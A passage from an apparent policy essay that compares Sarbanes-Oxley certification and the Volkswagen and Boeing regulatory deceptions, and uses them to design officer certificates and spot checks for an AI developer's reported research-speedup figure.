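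The case against Larkmoor would be strongest if executives had shown the 2.5 to the board, which used it to decide how many researchers to hire. Larkmoor would then have given the state one figure and relied on another, much as the pharmacies allegedly did with their prices. The company could still win if the board's slide described the 2.5 as a measure of researchers' productivity and the regulator had asked about overall progress. If the slide was headed "AI research speedup", it might be enough on its own for the Attorney General to prove the case.

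### Writing the rule so that someone can sign it

The simplest remedy is to require a range. An officer can sign "between 1.2 and 2.5" without claiming more certainty than the team has, and the regulator learns that the audit line falls inside the range. The objection is that a nervous company will file a range too wide to be useful. Legislators could discourage this by basing the audit decision on the top of the range, so that padding it upward could trigger an audit. The company would then be tempted to lower the top, but it would need a reason to exclude a figure that its own staff had calculated.

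Fixing the method in advance would prevent the company from choosing a method by its result. But research changes quickly, and a method that worked in January may miss most of what agents do by December. If the company picks the method, it may also pick the one it expects to keep producing low figures. A regulator could set the method and let companies propose changes, on condition that they report figures from both the old and new methods for a year. Accounting rules have a similar requirement, since a company that voluntarily changes an accounting method generally has to restate earlier years for comparison.

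Disclosing every estimate goes furthest towards satisfying the omissions test, because the company would have little left to omit. Taken literally, though, the duty would cover an engineer's guess in a chat message, and the regulator would receive hundreds of numbers without knowing which ones mattered. A narrower duty could cover only estimates that the company used to make a decision or that reached an executive or the board, such as the 2.5 on the board's slide.

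Finally, the officer could certify the process instead of the number. The certificate might contain four statements:

- The team used the method on file with the regulator, or the report describes the change and when the team made it.
- The report lists every estimate that an executive or director received during the quarter.
- Nobody asked the team to change a method or a figure because of the result.
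- The company did not use a different speedup figure for its own planning.

Each of these four statements is either true or false, and an investigator could test them against emails, calendars and board slides without calling an expert on the speed of research. A company can still follow a bad method perfectly, and then nobody vouches for the one thing the regulator wants to know. But an officer's signature adds little to a number the officer can't check.

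## Executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires the chief executive and finance chief of each listed American company to certify every quarterly and annual report. Chief executives therefore sign for figures they can't check themselves. Researchers and prosecutors have had more than two decades to find out whether certification makes the reports more accurate.

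### How signed and audited accounts came to be false

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors already had to sign its annual report, and an outside firm had to audit its accounts. Enron, an energy trader, met both requirements while it moved debts and losses into partnerships that its finance chief ran. It also counted the profit it hoped to make on long contracts as income in the year it signed them. At WorldCom, a telephone company, the finance department recorded as investments billions of dollars in fees for using other companies' networks. Accountants spread the cost of an investment over many years, so WorldCom's current profit looked much larger than it was.

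Arthur Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom. According to the Congressional Research Service, a former Andersen partner pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice over the Enron audit, and the firm was convicted on the same charge in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction three years later. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress that he was not an accountant. Bernard Ebbers, who had run WorldCom, testified at his trial that he had left the accounts to others. Juries convicted both men of fraud, but Congress wanted to make it harder for executives to excuse themselves by claiming ignorance of the accounts.

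The act created a body to inspect auditors and limited the consulting work auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Four of its provisions matter most for executives.

Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief each certify that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They also certify that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They take responsibility for the company's controls, which are routines that catch errors and fraud, such as having one employee approve the payments that another requests, and they state that they have evaluated them. The section's text on Justia also requires them to have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the controls and about "any fraud, whether or not material" that involves managers or employees with a significant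 role in the controls.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, which states that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Signing a false certificate is a crime with two penalty levels, set out in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer signed "willfully", the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. Both levels require knowledge, so it is unclear what "willfully" adds. Carelessness is not a crime under either. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* argued for criminalising recklessness too, but Congress has not done so.

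Section 404 requires management to publish a yearly assessment of the company's controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also test those controls. Under Section 404, a company can leave a weakness in place as long as it discloses it. The requirement to have good controls was already in a 1977 law, as Coates and Srinivasan (2014) point out in *SOX after Ten Years*.

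Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must return any bonuses and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the false report, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that time. Only the SEC can enforce this section, and it doesn't have to show that the officer took part in the misconduct. In 2009 it sued a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto without accusing him of any wrongdoing, and he later agreed to return about $2.8 million.

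### The signatures underneath

A chief executive can't check the books of a hundred subsidiaries, so large companies commonly have other people sign certifications before the chief executive does. Lawyers call this sub-certification, and the act doesn't require it.

Certification usually moves up through the company each quarter. A factory's accountant signs a letter confirming its sales and stock figures and listing any exceptions. The head of the division reads the letters from every factory and signs one for the division. A committee of lawyers, accountants and managers reviews the exceptions and the draft report, and the chief financial officer and chief executive sign last.

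Larkmoor could build the same chain of signed letters for its AI research speedup. The engineer who runs the project database would certify the start dates, each research team's leader would list the models the team had used, and the head of measurement would certify the method. In the case where Larkmoor left an unreleased model out of its filing, the leader of the team that had used it all quarter would have had to name it or sign a false letter. The software fault that gave projects the wrong start dates might still go unnoticed, because an engineer can sign such a letter without opening the database. A letter that had to include the result of a spot check on 20 projects would be harder to sign out of habit.

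The chain of certifications can also protect the top executive, because 40 letters from subordinates reporting no problems are good evidence that she had no reason to doubt the figure.

### Whether the reports improved

The cleanest evidence on certification comes from an SEC order issued shortly before the act. On June 27, 2002, the commission told the heads of 947 companies, all with revenue above $1.2 billion, to certify their accounts under oath or explain under oath why they could not. For 688 of them the deadline was August 14. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no unusual share price movements, either when companies certified or when they failed to. More than 95% had certified on time, and the rest were bankrupt or already had well-known accounting problems. Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that the market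 "had already sorted out which were good or bad."

Other researchers disagreed. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reported that share prices rose on average when companies certified. Hirtle's *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2005) estimated that certification under the same order raised the share prices of 40 banking groups by 0.85% to 1%. The gains were largest at banks whose assets outsiders find hard to value. That would be encouraging for AI reports, because outsiders know very little about an unreleased model. But the price rise on certification day was statistically significant only for banks that signed at least five days early, and the estimate assumes that their signatures also reassured investors about the other banks.

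A flat share price also wouldn't prove that the order had no effect. If an executive corrected the accounts in July because she had to swear to them in August, investors might have seen only an ordinary report. Researchers have to look at the accounts to detect such an effect.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for signs that managers had adjusted profits at 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. They examined accruals, the part of profit that a company has not yet received or paid in cash, which depends heavily on the company's own estimates. For each industry and year, they calculated the accruals to expect from a company's sales growth and its property and equipment, then subtracted those from its actual accruals. A large remainder suggests that managers used estimates to adjust profit. The remainders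 grew until 2002, peaked around the time of the accounting scandals and then fell.

But managers can also raise reported profit by changing what the company does. They can cut research or advertising in December, offer discounts to pull sales forward, or make more goods than they can sell so that the factory's fixed costs are spread over more units. These practices cost shareholders more than accounting manipulation does and are harder to detect. Cohen and colleagues found that signs of them increased after 2002, particularly at companies that had only just met a profit target, but warned that they could not separate the act's effect from that of the scandals and prosecutions around it.

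Later studies only partly support their result. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the conclusions but found that the trends depended on some of the research choices and that the substitution between accrual and real earnings management was weaker after 2002. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reported that both kinds fell at first, and that accrual manipulation later returned to its old level while manipulation of real operations stayed low.

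The possibility still matters for a speedup figure because Larkmoor could do something similar. If the regulator measures computing use in the last month of each quarter, Larkmoor can move its heaviest agent work to the first two months. Every number in the filing would be correct, and the chief executive could sign it honestly.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the act and concluded that reporting quality appears to have risen. They found the research on what caused the rise weak, because nearly every large listed company came under the act at once, which left no comparable companies outside it. The best evidence in the review concerns section 404, which exempted companies with a market value below $75 million. Companies just above the line reported more conservative profits in 2004 than those just below it, and paid 86% more in audit fees.

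Among companies that later had to make a material restatement, only 32.4% had reported a weakness in their controls beforehand. The companies that had reported one were then more likely to face shareholder lawsuits, SEC sanctions and the departure of managers than those that had not, apparently because managers at the latter could plausibly claim that they hadn't known. The act was meant to stop executives from pleading ignorance, but it left some better off for not finding the problem. Anyone copying it for AI reports should avoid repeating this serious design flaw.

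### Scrushy, Block and the missing prosecutions

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act. Prosecutors accused him of directing a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, and the indictment included three counts of false certification. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports that 15 former executives had pleaded guilty and that five former finance chiefs testified against him. The jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2005. A different jury convicted him a year later in an unrelated bribery case (the Department of Justice's *Former Alabama Governor Don Siegelman, Former HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Convicted*). In 2009, an Alabama judge in a shareholder suit, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

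Brian Block's case is a closer parallel to a false speedup figure. Block was finance chief of American Realty Capital Partners, a property company that published a cash-flow measure called AFFO, calculated by its own method outside the standard accounting rules. In 2014 an employee told him that the method had inflated the first-quarter figure from $0.23 a share to $0.26. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners (“ARCP”) Found Guilty*, Block and two colleagues then put invented numbers into a spreadsheet so that the second-quarter report would not expose the error, and he signed both certificates. A jury convicted him in 2017 on two counts of false certification, along with securities fraud and other charges, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months.

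The employee's warning and the invented numbers proved the lie, so the jury did not have to decide which measure of cash flow was best. The memo would serve much the same purpose in Larkmoor's case.

HealthSouth's William Owens and Weston Smith had pleaded guilty to certification offences and other charges. Including Scrushy and Block, the well-documented section 906 cases cover four defendants at two companies, with two guilty pleas, one conviction and one acquittal. Prosecutors have added the charge to other fraud indictments and nobody seems to keep a full tally, but executives sign tens of thousands of these certificates a year. The charge rarely adds much to a fraud case. Litigators told The New York Sun in *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* that it would probably have been just one more guilty count against Ebbers.

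The SEC seldom uses section 302, though it could do so far more often because it doesn't need to prove a deliberate lie. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) found in *Unflexed Muscle* that enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies is almost nonexistent. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog counts fewer than two dozen certification cases against executives from 2020 to 2024, while the commission filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2023 alone. It has never brought a case solely over a negligent certificate. Frequent punishment for false certifications therefore can't have been the main reason for any improvement the act produced.

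### Signing at the top of the form

A signature may work without any threat, by reminding people to be honest. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published an experiment that seemed to show this. They paid 101 volunteers for solving number puzzles and let them report their own scores on a form that resembled a tax return. Of those who signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before filling in the form, 37% overclaimed, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign.

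A field experiment in the same paper covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who could lower their premiums by understating how far they drove. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more. Several government agencies moved their signature lines as a result.

In 2020 the five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not repeat the effect. Signing first made no difference in five variations with 4,559 people, or in a later close copy of the first experiment with 1,235. They also noticed that the odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

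A year later the statistics blog Data Colada explained why by showing that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The distances driven were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none above that, whereas real drivers' distances cluster around an average. Half of the original odometer readings also appeared to be near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in the puzzle experiment, and Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure. She denies wrongdoing.

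The remaining evidence that signing makes people more honest is thin. Most of the studies compared different places for the signature, so they provide little evidence about whether having one matters at all. But a large trial on Guatemala's tax website, published in 2017, tested honesty declarations and other short messages on 627,242 taxpayers just before they filed, and none changed the average amount of tax declared. A legislature has no good reason to expect the act of signing to make an AI executive more truthful. The case for certification rests on its practical effects, such as executives asking questions before they sign and their subordinates having to sign too.

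### What the act reaches at AI developers

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its chief executive and finance chief must now certify its quarterly and annual reports. Executives at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, already do this. Section 404 gives newly public companies extra time, so Anthropic won't need a report on its internal controls until its second annual report. OpenAI remains private, and a private company that hasn't sold securities to the public generally doesn't have to provide these certifications.

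The SEC's forms have no item for a speedup figure, so one would appear in a certified report only if the company chose to include it, for instance to explain why research costs had fallen. The table shows what would happen if the same false figure appeared in each of five places.

| Where the figure appears | Sarbanes-Oxley certificate? | Main law against a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly or annual report | Yes | Section 302, section 906 and securities-fraud law |
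| Prospectus for a share sale | No | Section 11, the subject of *Omnicare* |
| Press release on quarterly results | No | Securities-fraud law |
| Blog post or system card | No | Securities-fraud law, if investors rely on it; state AI laws, if it concerns catastrophic risk |
| Confidential summary to a state | No | State AI laws |

Even in the first row, the certificate protects investors. A false figure has to be material to someone deciding whether to buy shares. That would be easier to show at Anthropic, which sells AI, than at Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising. Investors also worry about exaggerated figures, as in Block's case, while a safety regulator worries about understated ones.

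The certified report could still help that regulator. If Larkmoor were listed and told shareholders in its annual report that agents had made its research 2.5 times as fast, its officers would have vouched for the claim. SEC guidance from 2020 asks companies that publish such measures to define them, explain the calculation and disclose changes in method. If Larkmoor's confidential filing gave a figure of 1.5, the regulator could compare the two definitions and ask the same officers to explain the gap. The simplest way for Larkmoor to avoid that comparison is to leave the speedup out of its annual report, since a company generally commits no securities fraud by staying silent about something it had no duty to disclose.

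### A certificate for an AI report

A law that wants somebody to vouch for the speedup therefore has to write its own certificate. It could begin with the four statements about process that make an uncertain estimate signable, which cover the method, the estimates that reached executives, pressure to change the result and the figure used for planning. Borrowing from section 302, it might then add:

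1. I have read this report and the documents listed in Annex A, and I have questioned the people who prepared the speedup figure.
2. As far as I know, the report contains no materially false statement and omits nothing that would make it misleading, including about models the company has not released.
3. I know of no request to change the timing of research because of its effect on the figure.
4. The company has tested its records of models, projects and computing use within the past 90 days. I have told the auditor and the board about every serious weakness, and about any attempt to interfere with the figure, however small.
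5. The people named in Annex B have signed for the parts they control. Their signatures do not reduce my responsibility.

The chief executive and the head of research would both sign under penalty of perjury, as in the early version of SB 1047, but neither would be swearing that the speedup is 1.6. The third addition addresses Larkmoor's trick of moving agent work out of the measured month, which section 302 probably would not cover.

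The objection that executives can't check the figure is weakest against this wording because, like the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, it covers only what the officer knows. But speedup estimates have no equivalent of accounting's detailed rulebook or of a ledger that an auditor can test.

Scapegoating is a bigger worry. At HealthSouth the subordinates pleaded guilty and the chief executive was acquitted. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute describes companies that avoided indictment while employees they had dismissed fought the charges alone. At Larkmoor the easiest person to blame would be the head of measurement, who signs for the method. The last addition, on the signer's own responsibility, helps a little. Copying section 304 would help more, because it takes money from top executives without proof that they knew. Suppose the chief executive received a $6 million bonus in the year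 after Larkmoor filed 1.5, and investigators then found that the measurement team had hidden an estimate of 2.5 from her. She would lose the bonus, which is six times the most California can fine the company for one false summary. That would give her a strong reason to ask for all the estimates before signing. It would also be harsh on an executive whose staff had deceived her, so a legislature might limit the penalty to cases where somebody inside the company knew the figure was false.

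Critics of Sarbanes-Oxley argue from experience that compliance can become box-ticking. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that companies may design their controls to be easy to audit instead of effective, and that restatements remain common. Compliance can also protect executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies that had to meet all of the act's requirements with others that had a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from one of them. After announcing a restatement, the exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives. The researchers think that meeting the stricter standard made a company look legitimate and so reduced the pressure on it.

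The list of estimates is harder to fill in by rote than a standard paragraph, because it changes every quarter. The regulator could also pick one sub-certificate from each filing and ask for the records behind it, which would take an examiner a day or two. The law should state that a complete certificate is no defence to a false report, and that disclosing a weakness before anyone else finds it counts in the company's favour. Otherwise Larkmoor's lawyers will notice, as some managers seem to have done under section 404, that executives are safer if they never ask about weaknesses.

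## Volkswagen and Boeing: certified reports that misled regulators

American car and aircraft regulators can inspect the companies they oversee, unlike investors who read a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. The regulators employ engineers, test products and can keep a product off the market. Volkswagen and Boeing were still able to mislead them because, in both industries, manufacturers do most of the testing and regulators rely on the manufacturers' account of the results.

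### What Volkswagen had to sign

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. The Department of Justice described the procedure in the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The company applies separately for each model year and each group of similar vehicles. It tests the cars on a dynamometer, a set of laboratory rollers, while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. It sends the EPA the results with a signed application. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own approvals, under limits at least as strict as the EPA's.

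The application must also describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses something, such as speed or temperature, and uses it to change how the emissions controls work. Many of these devices are legal, but one that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device" unless the official test substantially covers those conditions, the car needs the device to prevent damage or an accident, or the device works only while the engine is starting.

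Volkswagen's representative signed a statement that, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", nothing in the emissions system would create an unreasonable risk to public health beyond what the standards allowed. The laboratory results in the application were real, since the cars did emit that little on the test rollers. But the application falsely claimed that the cars met the standards, and it left one device off its list of devices. The phrase "information and belief" would have covered an honest mistake, but at least six supervisors knew about the omitted device.

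### How the car recognised the test

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, was about to take full effect. Their supervisors concluded that they could not build an engine that met the limit and also attracted enough buyers. The engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and used software to detect emissions tests. Regulators publish the speeds a car follows in the test, so the software could recognise the pattern. It ran the emissions controls fully when the car's driving matched the pattern and cut them back otherwise.

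The software in Audi's larger engines did something similar with AdBlue, a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. It injected less AdBlue on the road than in tests, so the cars could have a smaller tank and a bigger boot.

In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which the hardware could not withstand for long. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. The software detected tests partly by checking whether the steering wheel was turning, since cars tested on rollers are not steered. Volkswagen installed the new version during maintenance on cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update improved the cars.

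Staff objected more than once. In November 2006 engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers explained the software to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. Volkswagen kept filing applications for each new model year.

### Three cars on the road

European measurements had shown that diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible by testing diesels sold under the stricter American limit, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University emissions research centre that did the work. The ICCT was not looking for fraud. The contract was worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

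In 2013 the centre's engineers fitted a portable analyser to three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and one from another manufacturer, and drove them over five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. CARB tested the two Volkswagens on rollers in its own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

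| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the rollers | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | A little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C (another maker) | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

Vehicle A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Differences between the test procedures could not explain this gap, because the engine was already warm on the road, and a warm engine normally pollutes less than a cold one.

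Emissions varied somewhat with driving conditions, which later helped Volkswagen's excuses sound plausible. Vehicle B's emissions averaged six times the limit over nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues suggested an innocent cause for some of Vehicle A's emissions, which rose while the car was cleaning its soot filter. They limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone.

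### Eighteen months of explanations

CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen why the readings differed. Volkswagen's engineers set up a task force to prepare answers, and their supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April 2014 the task force briefed a supervisor on the fines Volkswagen could face for each car if the regulators found out. He still did not confess, since a confession would also have brought the fines.

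In October 2014 Volkswagen told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems had caused the difference. It offered software and hardware fixes and announced a voluntary recall in December. CARB kept testing the cars and asking more specific questions.

The regulators made more progress when they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015, two Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB. At the August 19 meeting, one employee ignored his instructions and explained that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted on September 3 that it had used a defeat device, and the EPA made the violation public two weeks later.

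CARB had less success when it relied on questions alone. In January 2015 it refused to approve Audi's larger diesels until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Audi began to admit the truth only in November, after the EPA accused it of a violation.

### What Volkswagen and its managers paid

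The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion. Volkswagen had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the pollution they caused. Together these come to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars, although much of the money went to buy the cars back or repair them. One of the three crimes Volkswagen pleaded guilty to was obstruction of justice, because employees had deleted documents after an in-house lawyer hinted that they should.

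American prosecutors had more trouble reaching the people responsible. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the American office that dealt with the regulators, was arrested while he was on holiday in Miami and sentenced to seven years in prison. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months. Five other indicted executives stayed in Germany, IndustryWeek reported.

In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers. Jens Hadler, a former head of diesel engine development, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who had led development for the Volkswagen brand, received a suspended sentence of 15 months, Fortune (2025) reported. The verdicts are under appeal. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*, the last major trial began on November 24,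 2026, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. That is more than 22 years after engineers designed the software.

The EPA also told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Volkswagen had to agree to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed them.

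### Boeing: checking a design on the regulator's behalf

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which shows that the design meets safety rules. The FAA has long let private engineers make some of the necessary findings on its behalf, a practice known as delegated certification. Since 2009 Boeing has had its own unit for this work. The unit's members are Boeing employees, but they act for the FAA when they judge whether a part complies with the rules.

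The unit had about 1,500 members while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA decides which findings to make itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans by late 2016.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the original design it worked only at high speed. During testing in 2016, engineers extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A faulty reading from a single sensor could now set it off shortly after take-off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian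 Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The criminal case concerned a decision that the FAA had not delegated. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots needed to switch from the older 737 to the MAX. Boeing wanted a short computer course, because simulator sessions would cost airlines far more. Boeing had described MCAS to the group as a system for rare, high-speed conditions. The group agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report, and the pilots' manuals left it out too.

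Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, dealt with the group. In November 2016 he noticed in a simulator that MCAS was working at low speed, and he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither corrected the record. Prosecutors also alleged that Boeing kept concealing information about the changes to MCAS while airlines were flying the MAX, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021).

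Other people at Boeing and the FAA also knew relevant facts about MCAS. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee later found that at least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it, and that no rule required them to. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single failed sensor could set MCAS off. Within the FAA, test pilots knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but certification engineers and the training group told the inspector general that they had not known.

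### The 2021 agreement and the pilot's trial

In January 2021, Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. The charge was conspiring to defraud the Aircraft Evaluation Group. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the speeds at which MCAS worked.

Most of the $2.5 billion Boeing had to pay was compensation. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of people who died, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty matched the prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty of that size would leave a company ahead on average if it had any chance of escaping detection. According to PubKGroup, prosecutors did not require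 an independent monitor because they concluded that specific individuals were responsible and that the misconduct was not pervasive.

Forkner was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors relied heavily on his message, but his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expansion and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four remaining fraud charges after less than two hours.

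The acquittal is easy to understand. When Forkner first described MCAS to the FAA, he believed the description. The engineers who had changed the software were not the ones who spoke to the training group. The message proved that he later learned the truth, but to convict him the jury had to find that he then schemed to defraud Boeing's customers. Nobody at Boeing had written down a plan to deceive, as Volkswagen's supervisors had.

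### The plea deal and the end of the case

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, two days before the agreement was due to expire. In May prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken its promise to run an effective programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, pay a second penalty of $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years.

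Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024 because it gave the court too little say over the monitor and told the Justice Department to consider diversity when choosing one. In May 2025 prosecutors and Boeing reached a new agreement that required no guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a consultant Boeing would hire. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* ("Boeing escapes trial, probably for ever"; Wicho, 2025) reported that O'Connor disagreed with dropping the case but granted the government's request in November 2025. Some families have had more success in civil suits. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight.

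Criminal law may allow a company to be held responsible even when the relevant knowledge is scattered among its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been unwilling to establish an intent to defraud this way, because the method doesn't require any particular person to have had that intent.

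The same thing could easily happen at Larkmoor. In January its head of regulatory affairs tells the state that an unreleased model only writes test code. In March another team lets the model choose which experiments to run, and research gets much faster. Nobody tells the head of regulatory affairs, who repeats the January description in the next summary. No one at the company has knowingly lied. The state AI laws would handle this better than criminal law because they also cover careless falsehoods. A court weighing Larkmoor's good faith would probably ask why the company had no routine for passing on such changes.

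Congress addressed part of the problem in a 2020 law that requires aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that manoeuvres an aircraft without direct input from the pilot. The duty continues as the design changes. An AI law could similarly require developers to report any internal model that starts doing a new kind of research, which would require them to find out what each model does.

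### The case for delegation

After the crashes, critics said the FAA had let Boeing certify itself. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Expertise is another obstacle, because the people who know most about a new flight-control system are usually the ones designing it. If a regulator hired them away, their knowledge would be out of date within a few years.

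Most delegated findings also appear to be sound. Members of such units make thousands of them on each aircraft, many about routine matters such as the strength of a bracket, and American airlines had no major fatal crash between 2009 and January 2025. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue. Defenders of delegation can point out that the FAA kept the training decision for itself and still got it wrong, because it lacked the information it needed.

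I think the defenders are right that the FAA needed to delegate, but their argument doesn't cover everything that went wrong. Engineers in the unit answered to Boeing managers, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey perceived undue pressure. The FAA also handed over work on MCAS before its own engineers understood how MCAS had changed. The 2020 law therefore requires the FAA to approve each person in a unit, and restricts delegation of critical new features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

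A similar arrangement for AI would give a few of a developer's measurement staff a legal duty to the regulator, which would approve them and could dismiss them. This would improve on the state laws, under which nobody inside the company works for the state in any sense. But the arrangement suits AI less well than aircraft. The FAA can safely delegate approval of a bracket because engineers settled long ago how strong a bracket must be. Speedup estimates have no comparable standard, so nearly every judgement in them would be new, like the ones the FAA should not have delegated.

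### A road test for research speedup

West Virginia's engineers could catch Volkswagen because they measured the same pollutant in the same cars under conditions the company had not prepared for. They could do this without Volkswagen's permission because they needed only the cars. A regulator could run a similar check on a developer's own records, but it would need legal access to them.

Suppose Larkmoor bases its speedup figure on a timed trial each quarter. Researchers in the trial can give an agent up to 10 hours of computing time per task, and they measure a speedup of 1.5. In ordinary projects, agents run overnight and use an average of 100 hours per task. Like Volkswagen's laboratory results, the trial's figure is a real measurement but a poor guide to normal use. After the quarter ended, an examiner could choose 30 ordinary projects at random and look up how much computing time the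 agents used. The examiner still wouldn't know the true speedup, but the tenfold gap would show that the trial did not represent Larkmoor's research.

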